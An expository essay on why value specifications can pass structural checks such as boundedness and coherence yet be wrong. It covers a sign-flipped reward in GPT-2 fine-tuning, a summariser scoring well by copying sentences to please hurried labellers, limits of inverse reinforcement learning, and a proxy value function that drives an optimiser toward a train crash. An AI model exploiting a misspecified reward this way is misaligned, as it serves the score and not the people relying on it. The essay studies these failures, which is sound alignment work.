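# Value specifications that pass every structural check yet remain wrong

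## What the structural checks test, and why a reversed goal passes them

A value specification is a formal statement of what counts as better or worse. Examples include an economist's utility function and a set of labels recording which of two answers people preferred. Another is a reward function, which gives a number to each state or action. Engineers train a learning system to make these numbers large. The designers of a specification mean it to express the values of some person or group, called the target values. The specification is wrong when it ranks options differently from the target values in ways that matter.

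A value specification is wrong in this sense when it does not match the values it is meant to state. Suppose a hospital wants its patients to get well, but its planning software scores a death above a recovery. The hospital has misstated what it wants, whether or not moral truths exist. Even someone who thinks that all talk of good and bad merely expresses feelings can agree that the software does not match the hospital's feelings.

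It is difficult to test directly whether a specification matches the target values, because people have not written down most of their values. Testing its form is much easier. *Incoherent Values* (2026), a paper on the preferences of language models, starts from the idea that trusting another agent requires confidence that its values are both reasonable and coherent. Structural checks test only properties like coherence, which concern the form of a specification, and do not compare it with the target values. Four such checks test for boundedness, coherence, invariance and robustness to rewording.

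Suppose a patient can end up in one of four conditions, and a specification V scores each condition, giving 1 for cured, 0.6 for unchanged, 0.3 for ill (worse off than before treatment) and 0 for dead. V is a reasonable guess at what a hospital wants, and it passes all four checks.

### The four checks

Boundedness means no outcome has a value above some finite ceiling or below some finite floor. V is bounded because its values range from 0 to 1. A function that awards one point per year of life, with no limit on the years, is unbounded.

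The usual argument for the requirement comes from a gambling puzzle that Nicolaus Bernoulli raised in 1713. In the standard version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and then pays the player 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of flips. The chance that the first head comes on flip n is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length of game adds one dollar to the expected winnings. Since there is no longest game, the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has no finite value. A player who maximises expected winnings should therefore pay any finite fee to play once, although three times in four the game pays $4 or less. The problem remains even if an extra dollar means less to a rich player, because one can restate the prizes in units of utility and the sum diverges again.

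A ceiling on utility keeps tiny chances of enormous prizes from outweighing every other consideration. If no prize can count for more than 2²⁰ (about a million), the first twenty lengths of game contribute one unit each, all the longer games together contribute 2²⁰ × 1/2²⁰ = 1, and the whole gamble is worth 21. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued for bounded utility on this ground. But boundedness doesn't determine how high the ceiling should be or which outcomes belong near it.

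Coherence means that the preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives four of them, for options that include lotteries, a lottery being an option that yields each of several prizes with a known probability:

- Completeness: of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
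- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a given chance of B, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of A, with C otherwise, whatever C may be.

The continuity axiom requires some lottery between cure and death to be exactly as good as certain illness. Under V, that lottery has a 30 per cent chance of cure and a 70 per cent chance of death, because its value is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, the same as the value of illness.

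The best-known practical argument for coherence concerns transitivity. Suppose a tenant prefers flat B to flat A, C to B, and A to C, and would pay $50 to swap C for A. If her landlord offers her each swap in turn, she agrees to all three and ends up back in flat A with $50 less, and the landlord can repeat the cycle. Decision theorists call her a money pump. A tenant whose preferences follow a consistent order can't be exploited this way.

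Invariance means that the ranking stays the same under changes that ought not to matter, such as rescaling. Multiplying V by 100 changes the scores to 100, 60, 30 and 0 but leaves every comparison the same, including comparisons between lotteries. The check catches errors when people treat rough rankings as measurements. For example, someone might score one pair of prizes 2 and 4 and another pair 0 and 5, meaning only that higher is better. At even odds, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the prizes in the same order, but the second pair now wins by 5 to 3, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

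Swapping people's names is another such change. If the hospital adds up V over two patients, "Ann cured, Ben ill" and "Ben cured, Ann ill" both score 1.3. If it counted Ann's health double, the totals would be 2.3 and 1.6, and the check would expose the favouritism. This check assumes that Ann and Ben count equally, which is a moral idea. But it determines only which outcomes tie, so a hospital that treated both equally badly would pass.

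Robustness to rewording means that an option has the same value however someone describes it. "Ninety of a hundred patients survive" and "ten of a hundred patients die" describe the same result, so whoever writes the description can manipulate a specification that scores them differently. This check also depends on an outside judgement that the two descriptions name the same option. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that standard decision theory assumes a description of the problem already captures everything relevant to the agent, and so offers no way to tell whether the description is legitimate.

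### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves open

Coherence has a special standing among the four checks because of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem concerns preferences over all the lotteries that can be built from a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries over lotteries. A preference relation over these lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected u is at least as high. The function is unique up to positive linear transformation, meaning that the functions whose expectations represent the same preferences are exactly those of the form a·u + b, with a greater than zero.

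The proof builds u the same way as in the ill patient example. It assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For each outcome in between, continuity ensures that some lottery over the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good, and that lottery's chance of the best outcome becomes the outcome's utility. Independence then allows each prize in any complicated lottery to be replaced with its equivalent lottery over the best and worst outcomes. This reduces the whole lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, which equals the lottery's expected utility.

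The preferences alone determine the utility function, including which outcomes count as "best" and "worst". For somebody who ranks death first, the construction gives u(dead) = 1 and is just as valid. So the theorem establishes only that a utility function exists for any coherent preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a standing puzzle for the theory, because there are many ways to have consistent preferences, and surely not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's own true ends.

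The theorem also holds in the other direction. Whatever numbers you assign to the outcomes, ranking lotteries by their expectation produces preferences that satisfy all four axioms. Coherence restricts how the values of lotteries follow from the values of outcomes, but not the values of the outcomes themselves.

### Turning the specification upside down

Suppose the hospital's programmer makes a sign error, and the software uses 1 − V instead of V. (Subtracting from 1 keeps the scores between 0 and 1. The functions 1 − V and −V rank every lottery the same way, since adding a constant doesn't affect the ranking.) The last column of the table shows a second wrong specification, which swaps V's scores for "cured" and "dead" and its scores for "unchanged" and "ill".

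| Outcome | V | Reversed: 1 − V | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| cured | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| unchanged | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| ill | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| dead | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The reversed function is bounded, since its scores also run from 0 to 1. In general, if V lies between a floor m and a ceiling M, then 1 − V lies between 1 − M and 1 − m.

The reversed function, 1 − V, is also coherent. Its expected value for any lottery is 1 minus the expected value of V, so it ranks all lotteries in exactly the opposite order, which is still complete and free of cycles. Continuity holds with the same lotteries as before. For example, the gamble with a 30 per cent chance of cure and a 70 per cent chance of death is now worth 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, which is the new value of illness. Independence holds because mixing two options with a common third one shrinks the gap between them but never changes its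 sign, whichever of the two is ahead. The software can't be turned into a money pump either, because each swap for something it ranks strictly higher raises 1 − V, so no series of such swaps can end where it began.

The reversed scores also pass the invariance checks. Multiplying them by 100 leaves the ranking unchanged. Their sum for Ann and Ben is 0.7 when one patient is cured and the other is ill, regardless of which one is cured. Multiplying by −1 is not a permitted rescaling, because it reverses the ranking, but this shows only that V and −V disagree, not which of them the hospital meant.

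For rewording the argument takes one line: if two descriptions of an option have the same V, they have the same 1 − V.

So whenever V passes the four checks, its negative passes too. This holds whether someone wrote V by hand or inferred it from people's behaviour, because the argument depends only on the numbers. The swapped column also passes, although it isn't an exact reversal: it has the same order as 1 − V but different gaps, so the two would rank some gambles differently. Invariance and robustness to rewording sort descriptions into groups that must share a score: "Ann cured, Ben ill" belongs with "Ben cured, Ann ill", and "died" belongs with "did not survive". Any specification passes if it gives each group one number, keeps those numbers within some finite limits, and ranks lotteries by expectation. Relabelling the outcomes of a passing specification therefore produces another that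 passes, as long as the groups stay together. For a single patient, a passing specification can have any of the 24 possible rankings of the four conditions without ties, and at most one of these matches the hospital's.

Adding a fifth check, for a formal property that has a direction, would not rule out every reversed goal. Risk aversion is one such property. Under the function √x, where x is a sum of money, a sure $50 scores higher than an even chance of $100 or nothing (about 7.1 against 5). Under −√x the gamble scores higher, so a test for risk aversion would accept √x and reject its negative. But √(100 − x), for sums up to $100, also passes the test, with the same two scores, and it favours less money over more. Swapping x for 100 − x defeats this check just as swapping cured for dead defeated the earlier ones. A test that mentions no particular outcome will always let some swap of this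 kind through. Excluding them all requires naming outcomes and ranking them, for example by stating that illness is worse than health. It is reasonable to require that of a hospital's software, but the requirement itself states one of the target values. Passing a structural check may still deserve some weight because it rules out some kinds of mistake, though it does not rule out a reversed goal.

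### A sign error at OpenAI

A reversal much like the programmer's happened in 2019, when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues were training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on several writing tasks (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). One task was to continue a passage from a book in a positive and happy tone. Hired labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. The researchers used these picks to train a reward model r, a second network that scores a continuation y of a passage x, and then trained the language model to write continuations with high scores.

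Chasing the score alone ruins the prose. In one sample from such a run the model wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly" and carried on in that vein. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from ordinary text, and trained on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the continuation, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A continuation that the new model favours and the old one would hardly ever have produced costs a good deal.

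Then a reorganisation of the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. The researchers write that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, which anyone would notice. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model kept to natural language while learning to write text that would be rated as low as possible. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when it was cheerful, and the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even from innocent openings. In the paper's words, the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during this and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

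Their account does not trace the bug through the code, and the formula alone does not quite explain what they saw, because changing both signs in it would turn the penalty into a bonus for strange text. The bug may have reversed R as a whole and reversed the penalty once more inside it, which would fit the outcome. The result would be −r − β log(π/ρ), which reverses the goal but keeps the original penalty.

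The paper mentions no structural checks on the reward, and none of the four would have detected a reversal, since −r has the same form as r. The researchers adjusted r to have mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the original model, and −r then has the same mean and variance. The continuations were 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so there are finitely many of them and both functions are bounded. The best possible model under r multiplies the original model's probability for each continuation by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), while under −r the factor is proportional to e^(−r/β). Both are well-behaved models of English close to the original, but they shift probability towards opposite ends of the labellers' scale.

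The error was exposed because people saw what the model wrote. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper, suggests a similar safeguard, modelled on the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, that would let any labeller stop a training run that has gone bad. A labeller can do this without knowing anything about the reward function, because she knows that the text is vile.

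A full reversal is at least obvious to the first person who reads the output. The same project ran into a mismatch that was harder to spot and involved no sign error. Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones in 96 per cent of cases for Reddit posts and 84 per cent for news articles. The model had achieved this by copying whole sentences, which it did 71 per cent of the time on the Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time on the news. The researchers disagreed with their own labellers and thought that the human summaries caught the overall message better. They suspected that labellers in a hurry were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to make sure that a summary was accurate. The reward matched the labellers' choices fairly well but was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted, and they had to read and judge the summaries themselves to find that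 out.

### When a correct specification fails

Failing a check does not prove a specification wrong either, because the target values may fail it themselves. The standard example is a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn. The first choice is between a certain $2,400 and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The second is between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 pay $2,500, with the remaining tickets paying nothing in each. Many people choose the certain $2,400 in the first case and the $2,500 gamble in the second, and they give a sensible reason: they would be upset to end up with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain, whereas in the second case they will probably get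 nothing anyway.

No utility function fits both choices. For the first, u(2400) has to exceed 0.33·u(2500) + 0.66·u(2400) + 0.01·u(0), which simplifies to

0.34·u(2400) > 0.33·u(2500) + 0.01·u(0).

The second choice simplifies to the same inequality, reversed. A specification that accurately records what these people prefer therefore violates the independence axiom and fails the coherence check. If their preferences are the target, any specification that passes is wrong about at least one of the two choices.

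Defenders of the axiom could remove the conflict between the two choices by treating "nothing, after turning down a sure $2,400" as a different outcome from plain "nothing". But they would then have to decide which differences between outcomes matter to the person, and according to *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, the theory gives no guidance on that. They could also reply that people should correct their preferences on reflection. Some people would, but others understand the argument and still keep both choices. The hospital, or whoever is writing the specification, then has to decide whose values it is meant to state.

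Completeness is in doubt for a different reason. A person may have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty. Many philosophers see no fault in that, because they hold that rationality makes demands on the judgements a person has without requiring her to have one about everything. A specification that leaves the gap open describes her correctly but fails the check. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes a broader complaint of this sort about the assumption, which it traces to economics, that a single utility function lies behind each person's preferences. It cites work suggesting that people's preferences vary with circumstances the researcher does not observe.

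Some designers break an axiom on purpose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers the shutdown problem, which is how to build a system that lets people switch it off. The paper first tries a utility in two layers, where a bonus γ lifts the upper layer above the lower one, but γ would have to depend on the number of tasks, which can be arbitrarily large. It then proposes a lexicographic utility, a list of functions in which the second counts only when the first gives a tie. Any chance of losing on the first function then outweighs every possible gain on the second. Violating the continuity axiom in this way is useful for a safety requirement that nobody wants the system to trade away.

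In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen called the idea of internal consistency "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can determine whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. The usual illustration is a dinner guest who takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but takes nothing when there is only one. Her choices seem inconsistent because she preferred an apple to nothing in the first case and nothing to an apple in the second, but they make sense if she thinks it rude to take the last apple.

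## Inferring a person's values from behaviour

An observer who knew nothing of the dinner guest's manners would have to work out what she values from what she does. Computer scientists call this task inverse reinforcement learning. It infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores highly on a given reward function. Economists estimate preferences from choices in much the same way, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the largest application they know of, researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips from Google Maps, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

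Drivers mostly take the routes they want to take, but in the rest of life people forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge their chances. An observer therefore has to infer both what a person wants and how those wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that an observer cannot separate the two from behaviour alone, however much of it they see.

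### One behaviour, any values

Suppose Nora eats a slice of cake every night. Her policy π gives her action in every situation. For example, when she is at home in the evening with cake in the fridge, she eats it. A reward function R represents what she values by scoring her actions in each situation from −1 to 1. A planner p turns values into behaviour by taking a reward function and returning a policy. Nora's good sense, biases and blunders are all part of the planner. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

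Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer already knows the whole of π, including what Nora would do in situations that never arise. He can predict her perfectly, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing.

Even so, he learns nothing about R. Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Whether Nora loves cake, hates it or cares only about stamps, some planner produces her trip to the fridge.

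Most of these planners are bizarre, but three pairs have very short descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function | Nora, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | values nothing and eats cake anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | wants exactly what she does |
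| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | hates everything she does and always picks the worst |

Since π covers everything Nora does, the greedy account applies to her mistakes as well as to cake, where it seems like common sense. If she burns her toast and loses her keys, the account implies that she wanted burnt toast and lost keys more than any alternative. Economists who infer preferences from choices by assuming that people choose rationally run a milder form of the same risk, since someone who fails at something she could have achieved may not have wanted to fail.

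All three reward functions would pass the structural checks, including the last, which is the negative of the one above it. Each pair also predicts everything Nora will ever do, which looks like a much more demanding test. Yet an assistant acting for her would treat her differently under each one. With the zero reward, it would have no reason to prefer any action. With the greedy account, it would keep her supplied with cake and burnt toast, and with the anti-greedy account, it would try to stop her doing anything she now does.

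The possible cost of a wrong guess is large. The regret of a policy, for a given reward function, is the best achievable expected total of reward minus the total that the policy achieves:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

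One evening with two options shows where the half comes from. The assistant serves cake or fruit, and Nora's reward for each lies between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, when the assistant serves something worth −1 and the alternative was worth 1. An assistant that always serves cake could have a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward is 0 when one option is worth 1 and the other −1, so its regret is 1 whichever Nora prefers. No strategy can guarantee a regret below 1, which is half the maximum. The bound assumes the assistant has no idea which values are likely. Real designers know something about this, but that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than π.

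### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Scientists face a similar problem, since endlessly many theories fit any set of data. They usually prefer the simplest theory that fits, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule fails when inferring a person's values from behaviour.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. For any compatible pair (p, R), applying p to R gives π, so a program for the pair needs only a short extra instruction to become a program for π. A program for π, in turn, needs only a few more lines to become a program for any of the degenerate pairs. To get the greedy pair, for example, one adds "score 1 if the action is what this program does, otherwise 0" and "choose the highest score". The shortest program for each degenerate pair is therefore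 at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair.

A reasonable account of Nora is probably much longer. She might enjoy cake, care more about her health, and give in when she is tired and the cake is in sight. Turning this into a planner would require numbers for how tired and how tempted she is, for every kind of food and every other weakness she has. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difficulty with anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory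 of human rationality.

Even if the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity does little to rule out a reversed goal. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of the reward function it receives and then does what p would do. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Reversing the reasonable account in this way gives a Nora who dislikes cake, wants even more to be ill, and acts on the opposite of her wishes with the same weakness for temptation. She behaves identically in every situation, and the program for this account differs in length from the reasonable one by only a couple of minus signs.

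A small difference in length can still matter. A common way to turn simplicity into probability halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit of program, so ten extra bits would make the reversed account about a thousand times less likely than the reasonable one. But the proof doesn't show that the reasonable account is shorter. For example, a programmer who writes Nora's values as a list of quantities to minimize has already put in one set of minus signs. Even where the reasonable account is shorter than the reversed one, it is still less likely than the degenerate pairs if they are thousands of bits shorter than it.

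Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result depends on the programming language, because the length of the shortest program does. Someone could invent a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the reasonable account of Nora and every other account takes millions of characters. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, but this constant can be as large as you like. The theorem therefore applies to languages in which the basic steps (applying a planner, flipping two signs, choosing the highest score) are short, as they are in ordinary programming languages. A language that made the reasonable account short would need to contain much of the answer to what counts as reasonable.

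Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. The paper's appendix considers measures that count running time as well as length, and the degenerate pairs still count as simple. It also considers requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude the three pairs in the table but not a mixture of them, such as one in which Nora is indifferent on some days and greedy on others.

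### An older ambiguity that more observation can reduce

Researchers had known since inverse reinforcement learning began in 2000 that behaviour does not fix a unique reward function. This older ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly how the person plans. Some of it is harmless, such as the fact that doubling every reward changes no choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes another form. Under a standard model of a noisily rational person, behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", an amount attached to each situation. Without any discount for delay, Nora would behave the same if she gained three extra points for entering the kitchen and lost them on leaving.

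Other cases can mislead the observer. Suppose Nora opens a fridge that contains cake half the time. Perhaps finding cake is worth 1 to her and finding none is worth 0, or the other way round. Opening the fridge is worth 0.5 on average in both cases, so she behaves the same. If someone restocks the fridge so that it has cake 90 per cent of the time, opening it is worth 0.9 on the first account and 0.1 on the other. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, because of this kind of ambiguity, a reward function learned in one environment can have the maximum error on the paper's scale in another, even if the two environments differ only slightly.

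But the observer can resolve this ambiguity by watching Nora with differently stocked fridges. If she is keener on the full ones, she likes finding cake. This works only because he assumes that she pursues what she wants. Without that assumption, her keenness would fit a Nora who hates cake and plans backwards just as well, however many fridges he tries.

### Getting the person slightly wrong

In practice researchers assume a planner, most commonly Boltzmann rationality, in which a person picks each option with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the option's value to her and β measures how reliably she picks better options. Suppose Nora now skips the cake one night in ten. Her odds of eating it are 9 to 1, so with β = 1 the inferred value of cake exceeds that of no cake by ln 9, or about 2.2 units of reward. If the observer should have used β = 2, the true gap is 1.1, but the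 error is harmless here because cake still ranks first.

Now suppose that Nora would rather not eat the cake but gives in to temptation nine nights in ten. The model still predicts her behaviour exactly, but it wrongly puts cake ahead by 2.2. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, a model of this type can reproduce any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. When the model of the person is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's own.

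Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which mistakes the standard models tolerate. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers the right best actions if the person's most frequent action in every situation is her best one and she takes every action at least occasionally. The observer recovers her full ranking of policies only if β is the sole mistake. A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no mistakes. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate (how much less the person values a reward for coming later), so an observer who misjudges how much Nora cares about next year can misread the trade she makes between cake and health. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found that very mild mistakes about the person can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. These are worst cases,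 and Lawrence Chan and colleagues found in experiments that improving the model of the person reduces the error.

Beliefs also make values harder to infer from behaviour. Nora might eat cake because she thinks it helps her sleep. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much uncertainty about an agent's beliefs and goals remains after observing its behaviour.

Recent work has relaxed some of the assumptions about the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as Nora trying the cakes at a new bakery. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time, he can learn which cake is best for her simply by copying her last choice. But the paper proves that no method can then guarantee a good estimate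 of how much she likes each cake. If he assumes instead that she chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with a known β, and that her own estimates of the rewards approach the true values, he can estimate the rewards well from how often she chooses each cake. Both guarantees depend on her coming to choose what she values, so neither applies if she gets steadily worse at resisting cake.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows the person to be slightly mistaken about her own objective and shows that the learned reward still works in new environments about as well as she does. "Slightly mistaken" means that, in every environment, a reward function close to the true one explains what she does. The guarantee does not cover Nora if her behaviour points to values far from her own.

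### Assumptions about who is being irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers a person's values has to add normative assumptions, which are claims about the person's values or rationality that observation cannot supply. One such assumption is that what Nora says in the morning counts for more than what she does at night. Somebody else might think that her morning remarks only repeat what she reads in magazines and that what she does at night shows her real self. Asking her doesn't settle the matter, because her answer is one more action, so it is part of π and every compatible pair already predicts it.

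Yet people make these judgements constantly, and they often agree. If Nora complained every morning that she had eaten cake again, most people would conclude that she had a weakness for it, and hardly any would conclude that she ate it for the pleasure of complaining. The impossibility result applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. This is the most hopeful part of their paper, since engineers could try to identify these assumptions and build them in.

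It is less clear how far the agreement extends. The paper cites research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. It also cites Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's study of the Allais choices, in which participants disagreed about which answer was rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A designer who relies on shared judgement can expect it to help more in interpreting a woman who regrets eating cake than in interpreting one who chooses a certain $2,400 over a good gamble.

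The missing information can also come from cases in which the goal is already known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network on examples of behaviour paired with the reward function each example was meant to serve. The examples came from simulated robot arms, with 100 demonstrations of each of 1,280 tasks. Some demonstrators systematically reached for the wrong place. In the extreme case they reached for the mirror image of the goal, much like Nora's anti-greedy planner. The network learned to undo the distortion whenever the goal could be worked out from the behaviour. In one set of tasks, the demonstrators only gestured towards where an object should go and never picked it up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered about 82 per cent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true rewards,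 while methods that imitated the demonstrators made no progress.

So an observer can learn to interpret a backwards planner by watching it pursue known goals. The simulator supplied those goals, but no one has such a list for Nora, and writing one would require already knowing what she values in some situations. The method also requires her to plan the same way in new cases as in the labelled ones. When the labelled examples missed parts of the environment that the robot later explored, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit without doing the task.

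A third source of evidence is the process inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a strong hand and calling a bet from Bob, who seems very confident. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him and believe, based on his manner, that she will probably lose. Someone who could read the program in her head could see whether it uses the cards or Bob's face to predict the outcome. But they would need to know what each part of the program represents, and the parts of a brain are not labelled.

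### Can behaviour ground values at all?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, goes further, arguing that no method that optimises a formal statement of values can by itself keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations. Spizzirri gives three grounds for this. Human values resist measurement on a single scale, the meanings of value words shift as AI changes the world, and, as David Hume observed, no set of facts entails a claim about what ought to be. The third ground applies to inferring values from behaviour, because records of behaviour are facts. A person who picks one option over another may be acting on a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding, and Spizzirri argues that we cannot determine which from behavioural data, however much we collect.

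Theorem 1 supports part of this, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's gap. But the argument treats two steps as one. The first, from Nora's behaviour to what she values, is an inference from one fact to another. Like a doctor's inference from symptoms to a disease, it needs assumptions about how the hidden cause produces the visible effect. Hume's gap lies in the second step, from "Nora values her health" to "the assistant ought to promote it", and whoever builds the assistant can adopt that as its purpose. The two steps aren't completely separate, because deciding whether Nora's morning or evening wishes reflect her values is partly a judgement about which of them deserve respect.

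More data is more useful than Spizzirri suggests. A single choice may look the same whether it comes from a whim or a misunderstanding, but whims pass, and people who have misunderstood their options usually choose differently once someone explains them. These patterns are evidence of a person's values if we assume that people tend to do better when they know more. The theorem rules out learning values from behaviour without any assumptions. With a modest assumption, such as Skalse and Abate's condition that a person's most frequent action is her best, we can determine what is best for her in every situation the data cover.

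Spizzirri anticipates this reply and answers that such assumptions only move the gap elsewhere. That is true, but it matters how much must be assumed. One sentence about how Nora plans is easier to state, dispute and test against clear cases than a table of everything she values. The sentence can still be false, as it is if Nora gives in nine nights in ten. The inferred values will then be wrong, and the fit to her behaviour will not show it.

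The paper describes its conclusion as an upper limit on what current methods can achieve, and accepts that they have great practical value within that limit. As an alternative, it proposes letting values develop in a system through interaction, as they do in children, and it acknowledges that designers would still have to specify the conditions and the criteria for success. But this alternative faces the same difficulty about evidence, because a child learning what her parents value also has only their behaviour to go on, including what they say. She manages it with the help of assumptions that a designer could in principle build into a machine that infers a reward function.

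## A bounded value function that is wrong about one state

Even if a designer overcomes most of these difficulties and obtains a specification that matches the target values almost everywhere, a system acting on it can still do far worse than one acting on the true values. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that one wrong score can be enough to produce the worst possible outcome.

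### The railway junction

In their simplest model the world has a finite set X of possible states. The human value function f gives each state a number from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best. Researchers train an agent that ends up with its own value function g, which also runs from 0 to 1. They can't guarantee that g equals f, but they can guarantee that the two differ on at most a share β of the states:

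Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ β, for x drawn uniformly from X

From here on, β means this share, though it stood for other things earlier. A function g that meets the condition is a proxy for f. This test compares the specification with the target values, which a structural check does not do.

In the paper's example, two trains arrive at a junction where the agent controls two switches. Each switch sends its train straight on or makes it turn. Turning slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

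| State | Human value f | Agent's value g |
|---|---|---|
| both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent's value function g is bounded, and if the agent ranks lotteries by their expected g, its preferences are also coherent. The function agrees with the human one on three of the four states.

What happens next depends on how hard the agent optimises. Cross and colleagues measure this by a number k, the optimising power, and one of their examples is the Boltzmann optimiser. It starts from an initial distribution p over the states and reweights it:

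Ω(x) = p(x)·e^(k·g(x)) / Σ p(y)·e^(k·g(y))

The best model in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment had the same form, with 1/k as the weight of the penalty for drifting from ordinary text. If the four states start equally likely and k is 10, their weights are e⁹, e⁷, e⁴ and e¹⁰, or about 8,103, 1,097, 55 and 22,026. The probability of the crash is then 22,026/31,281, or about 70 per cent, so the expected human value is 0.26. The last column below gives the result for an agent that optimises f instead.

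| Power k | Chance of a crash | Expected human value, optimising g | Expected human value, optimising f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | under 0.01 | 0.90 |

The ceiling on g doesn't prevent this. The crash scores only 0.1 more than the best outcome, but that makes it e^(0.1k) times as likely, and any positive gap makes the crash far more likely once k is large enough.

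### How few errors are enough

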